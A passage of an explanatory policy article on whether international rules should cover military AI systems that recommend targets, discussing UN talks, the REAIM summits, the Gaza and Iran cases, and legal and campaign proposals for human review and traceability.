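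Because resolution 80/58 addressed military AI in general terms and was not about Israel, governments that disagreed about Israel could support it. Its main sponsor was the Netherlands, which had abstained on the Gaza resolution in the Human Rights Council. The co-sponsors included Pakistan, which had presented the Gaza resolution, and Germany and Bulgaria, which had voted against it.

Support was lower for a text that made a demand. According to the United Nations record, the Assembly voted 118 to 9 on the same day, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the opponents. Nuclear powers have particular reasons to resist such a text, so the result is only a rough guide to how states would vote on a demand about conventional targeting.

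#### The exchanges of June 2026

The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Decision support was now on a UN agenda, but the United States, one of the states most closely associated with it, did not attend. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), of the human rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, report in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that Israel, another of those states, did not actively participate.

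Delegates heard from experts about targeting systems and about software that recommends courses of action to commanders. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), written for the Arms Control Association, gives as its main example the Maven Smart System, which American forces used earlier in the year to help identify targets in Iran. Gaza was by then one of several cases, but Human Rights Watch named Gospel and Lavender in a written briefing for the meeting, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), and called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

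Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Klare reports that they reached no agreement and that Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The programme left little time for the question. According to Joris and colleagues, only one of the thirteen sessions covered existing and emerging rules, and it lasted an hour.

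India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. The GGE had agreed on almost the same principle for autonomous weapons in 2019, and applying it to all military AI extends it to decision support. It would not settle much in the Gaza case, because the IDF already says that its officers make the decisions. The principle covers who is answerable for a strike, but not how closely that person must examine the evidence.

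Joris and colleagues also criticise the meeting for treating data as a neutral input. Militaries build these systems from phone records, facial recognition and other products of mass surveillance, and delegates hardly discussed whether collecting such data was lawful. This matters for Lavender, whose ratings reportedly drew on such data. A review that begins when a name appears on an analyst's screen would not cover how the data was collected.

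#### What could follow

The meeting had no power to adopt rules. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, its mandate called only for a factual summary to the First Committee. Just Security reported that most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which every member state could join. China supported a new process, while Russia preferred the UN Disarmament Commission, where decisions require consensus.

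The timing was awkward for the sponsors because the First Committee met in October 2026, a month before the CCW parties decided what to do about autonomous weapons. Many governments wanted to know that result before they committed to a second set of talks. The parties have since agreed to continue their talks until 2028, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. That removes one reason to wait, but any working group on military AI would now run alongside the Geneva talks and compete with them for the same diplomats.

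States would also have to choose between consensus and majority voting. Just Security suggests that Russia and the United States might be more willing to join a consensus process, since they could block any outcome they disliked. But that veto is the CCW's main weakness, and consensus would bring it into the one forum whose subject clearly includes Gospel and Lavender. Majority voting would allow states to adopt stronger language, but probably without the militaries that use such systems most.

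### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to widen the debate beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers. The summits took place in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (February 2026). Every state may attend except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia told the June 2026 meeting that REAIM was "destructive" and an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest.

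The first REAIM summit, in The Hague, ended with a Call to Action and the second with a Blueprint for Action. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), neither document contained binding rules or a recommendation for new legal safeguards. The Hague summit also set up an expert commission. South Korea presented the commission's report at a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, but the Council made no decision.

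The organisers wanted the third summit to move from principles to implementation. Only 35 of the 80 states represented, including Germany, signed its closing recommendations, Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* for the German technology site heise. The signatories said that governments should assess the risks of military AI in more detail and document decisions so that others can trace who is accountable for the use of automated weapon systems.

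Such records would be useful in the Gaza case, where the public cannot tell which strikes began with a suggestion from Gospel. But the recommendation, as Ermert describes it, refers to weapon systems, so a military could argue that it does not apply to an intelligence database. It is also voluntary and does not require governments to publish their records.

Human Rights Watch objects that the summits' documents use abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing duties under international law. Israel's submission uses the same language. It commits Israel to "responsible development, deployment, and use" of military AI but does not mention the disputed practice.

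The international commitment that Israel cites there is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary text led by the United States, not a REAIM document. Israel said it looked forward to joining future meetings on the declaration. Just Security reports that Washington has since suspended its work on it.

At A Coruña, it was campaigners who raised Gaza. Elizabeth Minor, head of policy at Stop Killer Robots, said in a press statement that Gaza and Ukraine showed how dangerous unregulated military AI is, and that states had done far too little to set legal limits. Her organisation had people at the summit. The recommendations Ermert describes, however, are about risk assessment and record-keeping in general. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

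## Should international rules cover systems that only recommend targets?

Stop Killer Robots, whose campaigners raised Gaza at A Coruña, did not at first ask for rules on software like Gospel or Lavender. In *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza*, the coalition wrote that Gospel was not an autonomous weapon but was part of a worrying trend towards such weapons. The statement is undated but includes a phrase the IDF published on 2 November 2023. The coalition took the same position on Lavender in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza*, written after the +972 Magazine article of April 2024. Both times it concluded that states urgently needed new law on autonomy in weapons, although such a law would not have covered either system.

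In October 2024, Stop Killer Robots cited the harm from Israel's military AI tools in a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee (*79th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*), but again asked only for the treaty. In 2025 its position changed. It wrote in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* that the treaty "alone may not be enough" and asked for further legal instruments on AI in the use of force. Its *Annual Report 2025* records that it had extended its mandate to AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, though the treaty remained the "primary objective". The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, wrote in the report that autonomous weapons are only the end of a "pipeline of harm", which begins when someone collects personal data without consent.

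By June 2026 the coalition also backed the call for a moratorium on AI-based targeting that Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, took to the UN exchanges. Two months later, ahead of the CCW Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) still advised states to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons first, and only then to take up issues that the GGE was not discussing.

### From Gaza to Iran

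The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, meant the argument was no longer mainly about Israel. On 3 March Fortune (2026) carried a Wall Street Journal report that American forces had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the attack. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains how Claude fitted into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use Maven to list targets of a given type, such as missile batteries, in order of importance. It also proposes which unit should attack and with what munition. After a strike it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

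By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is somewhat below Israel's 430 a day at the start of the war in Gaza, although the American pace was much higher in the opening days. It is uncertain how much of this depended on AI, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes Maven's exact role as unclear. Peter Asaro, vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, inferred from the short planning phase and the large number of targets that AI had probably helped to identify them. He told AFP, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2026), that the open question was how far people had really reviewed each target.

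On 15 June, as the UN exchanges on military AI opened in Geneva, the digital rights group Access Now and Amnesty International published a joint statement against AI in targeting. Access Now's press release (2026) counted more than 200 supporters, including groups and individuals. The final list in *Joint statement on AI in warfare* has 137 organisations, including Stop Killer Robots, and 165 individuals, among them dozens of employees of Google and Google DeepMind. The signatories say the military campaign in Iran follows Israel's example in Gaza. They ask states to halt the use of AI tools in targeting and disclose how they use AI in hostilities, and ask companies to stop supplying decision-support systems for attacks on people. Unlike campaigners who want better human oversight, they reject the idea that a "human in the loop" can make such systems acceptable at present.

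### When approval is a formality

Supporters of wider rules worry that a person's approval can add almost nothing to the software's recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias could turn decision-support systems into de facto autonomous weapons, with operators passively approving whatever the software recommends. They name Gospel as a system that could become one, because there is reportedly so little between its recommendations and an attack.

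Reported figures suggest that officers could approve Lavender's targets very quickly. At 20 seconds a name, checking the list at its peak would have taken 206 hours, so twenty officers working eight hours a day would have finished on the second day. At an hour per name, they would have needed 231 days. The first estimate assumes that every check took 20 seconds, as one officer said his did. The army's sample implies that roughly 3,700 of the names were wrong. Spending longer on the same check would have removed few of them, because an officer who only confirms that the target is a man cannot find a man whom the software marked by mistake.

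Even so, a person decides whether to strike, and may decide badly for reasons that have little to do with software. A commander in Gaza using a handwritten list could have done as much harm in each strike under the same reported limit of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior suspect.

Something similar may have happened in Iran, where an American strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February killed at least 157 people, most of them children. According to Klare, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology.

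Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty record. A former analyst said in a Sky documentary that many records had gone years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years. They argue that AI turns old mistakes into strikes faster and removes the pauses when somebody might have noticed them. They cite reports that about 5,000 targets were attacked in 96 hours, roughly one every 70 seconds, and that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 an hour. The military would need 1,000 people reviewing targets at all times to spend an hour on each one at that rate.

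Minab is weak evidence for this mechanism. Klare mentions a preliminary military assessment that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but also writes that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. The general point holds without Minab, because permissive rules and fast software multiply each other's effects. The rules limit how many civilians one strike may kill, and the software increases the number of strikes a military can prepare. Under the same limit, a target list ten times as long allows up to ten times as many civilian deaths. Stricter limits would probably have saved lives in Gaza even with Lavender in use, whereas a rule on software alone would have left the limit at 15 or 20 civilian deaths.

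### What existing law already requires

If states regulate only autonomous weapons, a military can stay outside the rules by having someone approve each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to Chatham House (2026), but a military could keep that promise with a 20-second check of each target. *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, similarly argues that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons divert attention from the targeting tools they are helping to build. Klare reports, for example, that Washington barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but its model was already part of Maven.

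The usual answer is that the law of war binds the person who approves the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* adds that people, not the system, must comply with the law. It says they should weigh all the information reasonably available, and it calls someone who attacks on the software's output alone a "human rubber stamp". On this view, officers who adopted Lavender's lists without checking them may already have broken the law, and the failure was in enforcing it.

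But the duty depends on what counts as "feasible". Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once fast targeting becomes normal, lawyers will judge commanders against that pace, and a check that nobody had time for will no longer seem feasible. Human Rights Watch replies that a military cannot excuse a missing precaution by time pressure that it created itself. States could endorse this interpretation of the existing duty without a treaty. That would address much of the complaint about token approval, though a court would still need to know how long the review took and what the officer saw.

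The duty to review new weapons raises a similar dispute. Under Article 36 of the same protocol, states must determine whether the law would forbid a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun say this duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but that it is "less clear" whether it covers decision-support systems, especially software components. The ICRC argues that the duty applies when software influences how forces use their weapons, because the software is then part of a method of warfare. Lavender, as the officers describe it, would meet that test.

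Even if states accepted the ICRC's reading, part of the gap would remain, because neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol. The duty to verify targets still binds them as customary law, but it is less certain that the review duty does. Israel has nevertheless endorsed such reviews.

A single review would also miss later changes in a system's performance. Officers reportedly changed Lavender's threshold from day to day, so a system that passed at one setting could perform much worse at another. The ICRC notes that training data can lose its value once fighting begins, because each side changes its behaviour, and that a system may then need re-evaluation or retraining.

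### Breadth, treaty politics and civilian protection

Some objections are more practical than legal. Decision support includes software for supply chains, conflict forecasting and wargames, so a rule covering all of it would be too vague to matter. Most campaigners therefore define their proposals by function. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), written for the campaign group Article 36, addresses only systems that process data to generate, identify or recommend targets. Gospel and Lavender, as reported, fit that description. "Where's Daddy?" might not, since it locates people already on a list. Maven would be harder to classify because the same program draws the map, ranks the targets and suggests the munition.

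Adding targeting software to the Geneva negotiations could also make them fail, since the states that already resist binding rules on autonomous weapons can each block a result. Many advocates of wider rules seem to accept this. Guyot and Moyes want states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and consider AI-led targeting separately, and Stop Killer Robots also wants other instruments alongside the treaty. This approach delays rules on targeting software that is already in use.

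The most serious objection to covering these systems is that well-designed ones may reduce civilian harm, a point made by the ICRC, which supports a treaty on autonomous weapons. Some militaries already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. AI could help them choose a less destructive munition, track where civilians are, or recognise the emblems that mark protected sites.

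Guyot and Moyes respond that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh harm in actual wars. Neither side compares similar attacks with and without AI. Even if AI made targeting more accurate, the number of wrong attacks could rise if militaries attacked more often. If a system halved the rate of wrong targets but let a military attack four times as many targets, the number of wrong attacks would double.

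Human Rights Watch proposes a moratorium on AI "as the basis for targeting decisions", which could still allow a program that warns of civilians near a target already chosen by other means. The joint statement's demand to halt AI tools in the conduct of targeting would probably stop that program too. Human Rights Watch's narrower wording addresses the ICRC's point better.

### SIPRI's three options

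Blanchard and Bruun's comparison of risks shows why states could not simply copy the rules for autonomous weapons. Someone who launches such a weapon must predict what it will do, and that prediction can go out of date while the weapon searches. Limits on where it operates, for how long and against what types of target reduce this risk, as does a way to switch it off. The user of a decision-support system may act on a false picture of the battlefield, or attack before anyone discovers that civilians are present. A time limit on the software would not prevent either error. The user needs to be able to challenge, correct or ignore a recommendation.

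For SIPRI, they set out three ways in which states could respond.

| Option | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons | States can use a decade of expertise on human control and an existing forum | The talks would cover either a very narrow set of systems or too many to discuss properly, and could neglect problems specific to AI |
| Create a separate process | States can examine the full range of uses, including data collection and human rights | Agreeing on the scope takes time, money and new research, and the results may duplicate or contradict the weapons rules |
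| Take no specific approach | States keep their flexibility and can discuss military AI as a whole | The results will probably be too general to reduce the particular risks |

Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process, though they think the evidence could justify any of the three options and that the choice will depend on what states are willing to support. The case for a dedicated process has grown stronger since they wrote in June 2025. If states added targeting software to the CCW talks now, it would be subject to the same vetoes as autonomous weapons until 2028, and the General Assembly's exchanges on military AI in general produced no agreement on rules.

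A dedicated process could be part of the First Committee's work on military AI, or an expert group under the GGE. Either could lead to contradictory rules, because a military can use the same targeting software with a person approving each attack or connect it directly to a weapon. If the rules were strict for the connected version and loose for the other, they would again encourage militaries to have a person approve attacks only as a formality.

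### Rules that campaigners and the Red Cross propose

Several proposals are specific enough to compare with the reported use of Lavender. The Human Rights Watch entries are steps it wants states to take before lifting a moratorium.

| Proposed rule | Proposed by | Likely effect on the reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not be the primary basis for life-and-death decisions | Guyot and Moyes | Officers could not adopt a list without examining the intelligence |
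| Speed and scale must stay within users' cognitive capacities | Human Rights Watch | Commanders would have to shorten the list or add reviewers |
| Systems must not use data gathered in breach of human rights | Human Rights Watch | The military might have to exclude much of its surveillance data on Gaza's residents |
| People may refuse the use of their personal data for targeting | Guyot and Moyes | Residents could object in principle |
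| States must review software that influences how they use weapons | ICRC | Lawyers would assess Lavender as part of a method of warfare |
| States must make AI targeting traceable and disclose the harm it causes | Guyot and Moyes | Investigators could learn which strikes began with a recommendation |
| Companies must not supply decision support for targeting people | Access Now | Little effect on software that a military writes itself |

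Some of these rules would be hard to apply. A resident of Gaza has no practical way to withdraw data from Israeli military intelligence, so a right of refusal would work mainly against companies. Guyot and Moyes also want to require companies to protect the data. "Primary basis" and "cognitive capacities" have no agreed measure. The IDF says it already forbids analysts to rely on the software alone, so it could claim to comply with the first rule without changing anything.

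Traceability seems the most useful place to start, because the other rules are hard to enforce without it. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that an American military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular air strikes had relied on AI. If the software logged each recommendation, the evidence an officer opened and the time before approval, an investigator could tell a 20-second check from an hour-long one. States could require such logs without first agreeing on how much review is enough, but militaries would have to let someone outside the chain of command read them.
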